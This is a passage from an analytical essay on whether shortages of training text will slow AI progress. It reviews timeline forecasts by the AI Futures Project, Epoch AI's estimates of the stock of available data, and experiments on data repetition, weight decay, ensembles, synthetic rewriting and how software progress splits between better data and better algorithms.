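| Lifland, December 2025 | Late 2030 in the model, moved to mid-2032 | Unknown model errors and data |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
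| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster progress in coding and a lower requirement |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Mid-2030 to January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed-up and revenue |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | The same new methods, and a comparison with the AI 2027 scenario |

In April, AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to new measurements from METR. Lifland had thought the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and he shortened this to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months. He also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder must handle from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. AI Futures Project did not list training data among its reasons.

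Changes to the model itself had shifted the date even more. Between the AI 2027 model of April 2025 and the one published that December, the forecast date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's median parameters, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributed about two of those five years to a smaller effect from early AI automation of research, and about one year each to updated parameters, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments.

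Lifland still listed data in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* repeats his December explanation almost word for word, again without a separate figure. The forecasting method had changed a good deal by then. The simplest version starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to an Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)]

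Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the uplift today (U₀), 20 for the uplift an Automated Coder would give (U₁), and 5 months for the doubling time (d). Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If scarce data lengthened the doubling time by one month, the date would be about four months later.

This method already accounts for any data shortage that is holding AI back today, since the shortage would have reduced the uplift that programmers report. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, made the same argument about AI's poor reliability in reasoning and alignment. He thought the trend should already reflect this weakness, but might slow if reliability improved less quickly than technical skill. By the same reasoning, a data shortage justifies an extra delay only if it is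 likely to get worse, and Lifland doesn't say in his short explanation whether he expects that.

The November update brought a much bigger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

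They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and none of these methods has a separate term for data. Before the update, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of the group, giving even odds that this milestone would arrive before 2029. If Lifland still made an allowance for data in November, it was too small to stop him from joining the others in forecasting 2027.

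METR's estimate is evidence that data wasn't preventing rapid progress at one leading company in late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, although he had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. He notes that people with long timelines often expect the delay to come between a Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that outperforms top experts in nearly every field, because AI companies would need data from outside AI research. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. He argues that faster AI research at Anthropic is no reason for people who already expected this bottleneck to change their minds.

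## Counts of available text and the training runs they allow

Kannegieter and Lifland adjusted their forecasts without estimating how much data exists. Pablo Villalobos and his colleagues at Epoch AI have estimated it for public text written by people. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of D tokens supports a training run of C = 0.3D² FLOP. For any ratio r of tokens to parameters, the formula is:

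C = 6D²/r

A forecaster then extrapolates growth in training compute to find the year when a run of that size becomes possible. After that year, developers have enough compute for larger runs than the text can properly supply.

### The first estimate, from 2022

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, counted ordinary and high-quality text separately. For ordinary text, they combined five methods, whose estimates ranged from about 10^14 words in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to about 10^17 words of recorded speech. They thought a single rich company such as Google could very likely get 10^14 words, and that all technology companies together might have 10^15. Reaching 10^16 would mean recording people's messages, phone calls and video meetings worldwide.

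The high-quality category covered books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, computer code and selected web pages, because editors, reviewers or readers had already filtered such text for usefulness. Villalobos and colleagues counted the available books, papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30–50% of a good dataset, and estimated a total of about 9 trillion words, compared with about 2 trillion in the largest training datasets of the time.

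The 2022 paper "Will we run out of data?" projected demand in two ways, by extending the past growth of datasets (more than 50% a year) and by applying the Chinchilla rule to a projection of training compute. In Epoch AI's summary of the results, high-quality text runs out in 2024 on both projections, with 90% intervals that end in 2025. Ordinary text lasts until about 2032 on the first projection and 2040 on the second. Barnett cited this estimate when he argued that compute would run short before data.

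The forecast for high-quality text was wrong. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the central estimate of the high-quality stock. Datasets have kept growing since.

### The 2024 revision

The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) raised the estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than books and papers do. Web pages are far more plentiful, so this multiplied the high-quality stock by five. Experiments had also shown that a model can be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the stock by a further two to five. Together, these corrections bring the old estimate to between 100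 and 250 trillion. Most of the increase therefore came from revised assumptions about which text is usable and how many times it can be reused, since people had not written much more text in two years.

Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training run to use the full stock of text in 2028, when the stock would be about 400 trillion tokens and the run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Their 80% confidence interval ran from 2026 to 2032, and much of that range comes from uncertainty about the size of the stock. By the formula above, 100 trillion tokens support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 1,000 trillion support 3 × 10^29. If training compute grew fourfold a year, developers would reach the larger run a little over three years after the smaller one.

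The median date assumes the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use a higher ratio, and the compute limit is inversely proportional to it. Meta used about ten times the Chinchilla ratio for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. If leading developers used five times the ratio, text would run out in 2027 instead, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a ratio up to 100 times Chinchilla's might maximise profits, depending on how much more people use a model when it improves. At 100 times, text would have run out in 2025.

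Villalobos and colleagues also considered ways to get more text. Ten million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, and adding both to the public web would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. But rival companies hold this material, much of it is probably low quality, and training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy. They had more hope for synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, and better data efficiency, which they expected to keep AI improving after public text ran out.

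### Adding images, video and synthetic data

Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling started from an estimate of about 500 trillion tokens of deduplicated text on the indexed web, more than 30 times the largest dataset known at the time. With 30 times the data and 30 times the parameters, a developer could use about 900 times the compute, or roughly 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

The internet also holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI guessed that each image or second of video would be worth about 22 text tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. It concluded that images and video might each contribute as much as text, and so allow training runs ten times as large. The gain is smaller under its central figures, which go from 500 trillion tokens of text to 900 trillion tokens overall. That multiplies the data by 1.8 and the compute by a little over three.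 Audio would add only another 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

At the high end of its range, Epoch AI assumed about 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video. If that stock doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80% of it, and developers go through the rest ten times, the result is more than 20,000 trillion tokens. The range for data is therefore much wider than the ranges for the other possible limits:

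| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electric power across a network of data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time for signals to pass through the model | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Given all the limits, Epoch AI expected training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP to be feasible by 2030, with power running short first and chips second. This ranking assumes that images and video are useful training data. Text alone supports only 8 × 10^28 FLOP, so if a language model learns very little from images and video, data runs short before power does. Epoch AI acknowledged that researchers had done little work on how well learning transfers from one kind of data to another. The difference by 2030 would be small, though,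 because if training compute grows fourfold a year, developers go from 8 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about eight months.

Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range but estimated how much compute it might take. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its existing one. By the Chinchilla rule, if the new model has N parameters, the old one has about 0.32N. The old model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token, or 0.63N FLOP. Epoch AI had earlier found that step-by-step reasoning takes about ten times as much compute and improves the output about as much as ten times the training compute would. Writing a token of good enough quality therefore takes about 6.3N FLOP, and training on it takes 6N. On these assumptions, a developer who relied entirely on synthetic data would need about twice as much compute as for training alone.

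This would be a modest amount of compute. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to generate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, as to train the program on them. But Epoch AI called its estimate very speculative and saw much the same obstacles as Kannegieter: synthetic text can be hard to check, and models that learn mainly from other models' output may get worse.

### Epoch AI's more recent position

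By September 2025, Epoch AI was more confident that data would not hold developers back this decade. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, keeps the estimate of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of public text and accepts that training runs could use all of it before 2030. But it forecasts that developers will still find enough data to keep scaling until then, as long as either synthetic data or images and video prove worthwhile.

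Part of the reason is the growth of reinforcement learning, which needs far less human text. The developer DeepSeek is thought to have used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to train its R1 model to reason. The model then trained on trillions of tokens that it generated while attempting the problems. Developers can increase the compute for this kind of training by having the model make more attempts.

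Demand for pretraining data is growing faster than the Chinchilla rule implies. Epoch AI found that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and language datasets 2.7-fold. Under the rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so datasets should have grown only about 2.1-fold a year. Developers must therefore have been raising the number of tokens per parameter.

Compute still seems to be on course for the 2028 date. Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing about fivefold a year, and lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that growth rate, training runs would become a hundred times larger, and reach the limit that Villalobos and colleagues calculated for text, just under three years after Grok 4's release. There may be larger runs already, since some leading developers don't publish how much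 compute or data they use.

### Why the largest models may need more text

In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Vladimir Nesov (2024) questioned whether 20 tokens per parameter is the right ratio for very large models. The Chinchilla experiments he cites used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than the run that would use up the text. If the ideal number of tokens grows with training compute C as C^b, the ideal ratio grows as C^(2b−1). The ratio stays constant only if b is exactly 0.5, and over seven orders of magnitude even a small deviation from 0.5 changes it substantially.

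Researchers have measured different values of b. For a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest Llama 3 model, DeepSeek's value of 0.47 gives 12 tokens per parameter and Meta's 0.53 gives 41. Measurements by the AI company Imbue imply a value of about 0.59, which gives 154. Nesov calculated that a run of 7 × 10^27 FLOP, which he thought possible by late 2026, would need 260 trillion tokens at 60 tokens per parameter. He also noted that the penalty for missing the ideal ratio seems to shrink slightly as compute grows, so a developer might be able to use fewer tokens.

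Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives another reason to expect a higher ratio. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of their parameters. The compute per token depends on these active parameters, so N in the formula C = 6ND counts only them. A sparse model can achieve a lower loss than an ordinary, dense one for the same compute. But according to measurements from January 2025 that Nesov cites, it needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model when one parameter in eight is active, and about six times as many when one in 32 is. This is plausible because the parameters that a token skips need training too.

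Nesov multiplied these factors by Meta's ratio of about 40. If 400 trillion tokens are available, the formula gives these limits:

| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | Compute at which 400 trillion tokens run out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla rule | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 60 | Dense model, with the ratio rising with scale | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 120 | Sparse model, one parameter in eight active | 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
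| 240 | Sparse model, one parameter in 32 active | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |

The last figure is about what Nesov expected OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, to be capable of in 2026. By his estimates, text could therefore begin to run short two years earlier than Villalobos and colleagues thought. The largest disclosed datasets he knew of, for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Five passes through a dataset of that size would supply only half of the 400 trillion. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP with the sparsest design would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times. Nesov thought that much repetition might work to some extent but probably not very well.

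These estimates depend heavily on the starting ratio. With DeepSeek's 12 in place of Meta's 40, the sparsest model of 2026 needs about 220 trillion tokens, and with Imbue's 154 it needs almost 800 trillion. Developers who are short of text can also choose a less sparse design, which would lose some of the efficiency of sparse models but still let them use their compute.

### Money and data in the 2050 forecast

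Nesov also forecast, from the cost of computing alone, that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. He estimated that the compute of a leading training system was growing about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, with a factor of about 1.4 a year coming from cheaper computing and the rest from larger budgets. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. Continuing the trend would take $140 billion in 2028, which he found just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he did not expect anyone to spend unless AI had passed important new thresholds by then.

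If budgets stop growing after 2028, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. Compute increases about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and at the slower rate another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050, even with unlimited text. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, commenters pointed out that chip makers might have to cut their profit margins and that budgets might still grow slowly. Nesov replied that lower margins could save at most about three years, but later accepted that 2045 might be a better date.

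Nesov then cites data as a reason why the second 2,000-fold increase would improve pretraining less than the first, but doesn't estimate how much less. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, 2,000 times the compute requires about 45 times the data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the stock of text was growing by about 7% a year and that this growth would slow. Even at a steady 7%, the stock would grow only about fourfold in 22 years.

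The limits on money and text partly overlap, so a forecaster should not simply add a delay for each. The need for text grows by 88% a year when compute grows 3.55-fold a year, but by only 18% when compute grows 1.4-fold. A shortage of money would therefore delay the shortage of text. If funding continued, compute would complete the second 2,000-fold increase by 2034, and a developer following the Chinchilla rule would then want about 18,000 trillion tokens. That is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030, which already includes images, video and repeated passes.

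Nesov said he couldn't rule out the slowdown, but in the discussion he added that he didn't particularly expect it. It would happen only if AI failed to earn enough to justify larger budgets. In 2025, Epoch AI found that AI companies' revenue had been roughly tripling each year, and calculated that it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. Spending about $200 billion on a training cluster could then make commercial sense.

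The slowdown also depends on reinforcement learning mostly bringing out abilities a model already has from pretraining. Nesov cited a study in which models trained this way did better than their base models when given only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. This suggested that the training had made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. The study covered only modest amounts of reinforcement learning, however, and METR found public models completing day-long tasks in late 2026, which makes it harder to believe that reinforcement learning adds little.

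### Text quality and the effect of a shortage

A token count weights a page of spam the same as a page of a physics textbook. Researchers can correct for this only roughly, by filtering out text that seems useless, and they are uncertain how much to filter. FineWeb, a widely used web dataset, leaves out about 85% of the tokens its makers started with.

Quality may also change how much a model gains from each further token, which would alter the Chinchilla formula. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a dataset to study how scaling changes when developers remove duplicates, filter text or have a language model rewrite it. They describe this as the first large study of the question. The counts by Epoch AI and Nesov instead apply ratios measured on particular datasets to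 the whole web.

Different documents can also teach a model much the same thing. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that descriptions of 10,000 churches might add little to a model's ability to work out what a building is for. If so, large datasets already contain many hidden repeats, and the useful stock is smaller than it looks. Another commenter replied that the world contains a vast number of rare things, and that even text with no new ideas helps a model learn those that appear only once in a hundred billion tokens. This would explain why more text keeps helping, but by less each time.

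Forecasters also can't infer from the date at which text runs out how much the shortage will hold AI back. In a simple model based on the Chinchilla formula, Villalobos and colleagues held the data at 300 trillion tokens and let the number of parameters grow. Performance eventually levelled off at what balanced growth in data and parameters would achieve with about 100 times more compute. The formula's data term is about 0.036 at 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, and making the model larger can't reduce it further.

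Data on a particular skill may also matter more for an AI milestone than a lower loss across the whole web. Villalobos and colleagues suggested identifying economically or scientifically valuable skills and the datasets needed to teach them, but did not do this themselves. In 2025, Epoch AI expected certain specialist data to become more valuable, especially hard problems with answers that are easy to check. Such data makes up a tiny part of any token count, so the total could rise by trillions of tokens while this data remained just as scarce.

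## Experiments on training with limited data

When new text runs short, developers can still use more compute to train on the text they have. Researchers have tested how well this works by training small models on a fixed amount of text with far more compute than they would use under the Chinchilla rule. The extra compute makes up for some of the missing text, but each further gain takes more compute, and the experiments give different results for where the gains end.

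### Training on the same text again

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much a model gains from each additional epoch (one complete pass through a dataset). They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models of the same sizes trained on new text. For example, if training on a billion tokens twice works as well as training on 1.9 billion new tokens once, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new one.

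By this measure, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02, or nearly as much as new text. Later epochs were worth less, especially for models that had read little text for their size. At 5 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of a repeated token had fallen to zero or below after eight epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter it was still about 0.65. Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

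critical number of epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The formula gives between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and nearly ten at 200, roughly the ratio Meta used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Developers who train small models on very large amounts of text may therefore be able to repeat it more times. But the formula comes from models almost 200 times smaller than that version of Llama 3.

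The best-known formula for repeated text is older. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

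- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of epochs after the first.
- R* sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. They estimated it at about 15.

A matching formula discounts parameters beyond the number that the unique text can support. With R* at 15, repetition has these values:

| Epochs on the same text | Equivalent amount of new text, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
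| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Training for four epochs on the same text is almost as good as training once on four times as much text. In the largest direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of text, even for natural-language tasks. The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens by Villalobos and colleagues already includes the benefit of repetition, so a forecaster who adjusts it for repetition would count that benefit twice.

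In this formula, more repetition can become useless but never harmful. Real models can get worse with repetition because they overfit, meaning that they begin to memorise their training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts repeated tokens in full but adds a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a constant fitted to hundreds of training runs. It grows with each epoch and with the ratio of parameters to unique text.

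They compared the formulas by training the model each predicted would be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The models' perplexities (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) were 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, respectively. With a fixed dataset and plenty of compute, a developer may therefore do better with a larger model and fewer epochs.

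Chai and Xiong predict that beyond a certain amount of compute, loss stops improving however a developer divides the compute between parameters and epochs. For 500 million unique tokens, they put that limit at about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, with 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues used a different training method with the same amount of text and were still getting better results at nearly eight times that compute, so the amount of text alone doesn't determine the limit.

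The experiments also disagree about what happens in larger models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that R* falls with both model size and the amount of training text per parameter. They project that four epochs is the right number only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models should use fewer. At a trillion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula gives an R* of about 0.2, so even unlimited repetition would add only a fifth to the effective data. This R* is far below 15, but it is an extrapolation to a model more than 1,600 times larger than any they trained.

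Chai and Xiong found instead that repetition becomes more valuable as the number of tokens per parameter rises. They measured the value of repeated tokens directly from training runs, and showed that inferring it from a fitted formula, as Qin and colleagues did, can turn tiny errors in loss into large errors in value. They also found that the effect of model size depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion when every model had the same billion tokens, but barely changed when the text grew in proportion to the model. Forecasters who worry about data expect models to grow faster than the stock of text, which is closer to the fixed-text case, where repetition loses value.

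### Learning more from each token

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best result a developer could get from 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then kept falling as the models grew, and the largest did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much text.

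They got a further gain from ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models improved results as much as having 3.75 times as much text would. They estimated a limit of 5.17 times by extending the trends to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The gain was similar at up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most they tried, and they predicted that it would persist with more.

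An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process each token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute with distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the output of another model or group of models (the teacher). Eight models, each with 300 million parameters, generated text together, and a single model of that size then trained on a mixture of this text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even when the teacher was a single model of the same size, the student did better. Kannegieter's comparison with photographs of photographs would suggest that the student should do worse, but here it still had the original text to learn from.

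This training takes far more compute than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which is about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP for 200 million tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 1,100 times as much. An ensemble of five such models takes roughly 11,000 times as much if each trains for 16 epochs, as Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb suggests. Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run short when training runs reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and no developer could multiply a run of that size by 11,000. Stronger weight decay requires no extra compute by itself, so it is the part of the gain that a leading developer could adopt most easily, unless it already has.

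Other experiments also suggest that weight decay matters. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual setting reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay to re-examine diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words. With standard weight decay and 100 million tokens, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model reached 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly tuned ordinary model.

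Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary models on the text both as written and with some words hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that having less text increases loss more in larger models. The Chinchilla formula can't represent this because it adds the effects of model size and data separately. A forecaster who uses it will probably overestimate how far larger models can make up for missing text.

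The gains may be larger for specialist data. Kim and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the published settings. About half of the ensemble's improvement over a single model trained with those settings on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated text, and the rest came from combining models. Better tuning might also have helped the model trained on 73 billion tokens, so the difference in data overstates the benefit of the ensemble.

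### Having a model rewrite the text

Developers can also have a language model rewrite each document, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether this helps when a developer has no better model to do the rewriting, in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text and trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. The rewriter was a model of the same size, trained on one pass through the same text. It learned to follow rewriting instructions from only 1,000 documents that a much stronger model had rewritten, so it had little chance to pick up outside knowledge.

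Models trained only on the original text began to overfit after about three epochs. At every model size, a mixture that included rewrites reached a lower loss than the best run without them. The best share of rewritten text increased with compute. For the largest model, it rose from 13% with enough compute for three epochs to 71% with enough for 24. On question-answering benchmarks, however, training on the original text alone gave better results up to six epochs' worth of compute.

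Roberts and colleagues included the cost of writing the new text in the compute budget:

C = 6ND + 4MfD

Here M is the number of parameters in the rewriter and f is the share of training tokens it writes. If the rewriter is as large as the new model and writes all the tokens, the total compute is 10ND, two-thirds more than for training alone. That is somewhat less than Epoch AI's rough estimate that a developer relying entirely on synthetic data would need twice the compute, although the 10ND total leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter.

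A second set of experiments used plentiful web text and a rewriter that another group had trained. The largest model had 22 billion parameters and used 10^22 FLOP, with rewrites making up 32% of its training text. Its average loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained without rewrites and 0.972 for the rewriter, which had used about ten times the compute. The new model beat the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, so a rewriter's ability doesn't strictly limit that of a model trained on its rewrites.

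A third of the improvement in the average came from computer code, which the rewriter had been trained on and the original web text mostly lacked. On Wikipedia articles, the rewrites lowered the loss only from 0.726 to 0.716. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the rewriter's outside knowledge, which a developer with the most capable model would find harder to get. When Roberts and colleagues started from a different web dataset, rewriting still helped, but less. They suspect that rewriting helps less when the original text is better.

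In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to write up to 32 versions of each document in a 200-million-token collection, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the results. The model performed as well as if it had been trained on 1.48 times as much original text, and more versions would probably not have helped much. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

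Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of this benefit may also have come from outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues used Llama because a model trained on so little text can't reliably follow instructions. They expected the method to work without outside help if the original dataset were large enough, and the results with the 5-billion-token dataset provide some evidence for this.

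Qin and colleagues were less hopeful, projecting that paraphrasing would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this. But that model had as much new text as it needed and a rewriter with outside knowledge, so it doesn't show what rewriting can do for a large model with a fixed dataset.

### What software progress consists of

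Most of these methods use more compute to train on less text. Forecasters usually measure software progress by how much compute it saves, so an ensemble that needs a quarter of the text but far more compute would not count as progress. The historical trend in software progress probably includes little of this kind of improvement, though it does include gains from better text.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, since either could let a newer model reach the same loss with fewer tokens. This affects most of the progress they attribute to algorithms. They attribute 16.8% of the improvement between a 2012 neural network and GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and datasets.

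A 2026 experiment directly compared the gains from newer model recipes with the gains from newer training text. The researchers chose a published recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. Because loss on a fixed dataset is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, the researchers used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They then calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or collection needed to match an older one's score.

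With compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer recipe by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiplied, changing both would reduce it by a factor of 44. The measured reduction was only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The newer recipe would therefore reduce compute by a further factor of about 1.25 for a developer who already had the 2025 text, and the newer text would reduce it by a further factor of about four for one who already had the 2025 recipe. The newer text saves more in either order, but each change's share of the saving depends on which comes first.

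Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and the split could be quite different at that scale. Many improvements to models make very large training runs stable or affordable, so they help little in small runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review that found the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to show their value. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text and may learn more from a huge mixed collection than from a small, excellent one that they have to read dozens of times.

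The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English. A coding test might have ranked the two datasets differently. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, synthetic data and examples written by experts, so it can't show how much data has contributed to the most recent progress.

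In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the trend that Ho and colleagues found, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over about a decade, by measuring individual algorithms. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from a small model, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Their estimate rose to 3,360-fold when they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, mostly because transformers, the design behind today's language models, gain a larger advantage over older networks as compute grows.

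That leaves a gap of about 6.5-fold. Better data could explain part of it, and Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of up to threefold for data selection, which they considered too uncertain to include. But the gap could also come from errors in either total, since their experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters. If they are right about transformers, part of what forecasters call software progress depends on growth in compute and would slow if that growth slowed.

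Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress reduces the compute needed for all training, including the stages after pretraining, about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't seem different enough to explain such a gain. Epoch AI thinks that better data and algorithms that work best at large scale both contributed, but isn't sure that they account for all of it. There may be no clean division between progress in data and progress in algorithms. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* counts reinforcement learning with checkable answers among the few recent algorithmic advances with a massive impact, and notes that it depends vitally on its datasets.

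A forecast with no term for data may therefore still project past improvements in data by counting them as software progress, and their contribution could be large. In the 2026 experiment, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same share applied to the 2.8-fold yearly gain implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate, better data would contribute a factor of about 2 each year and better algorithms about 1.4. If data stopped improving while training compute still grew fourfold a year, effective compute would grow less than sixfold a year instead of elevenfold.

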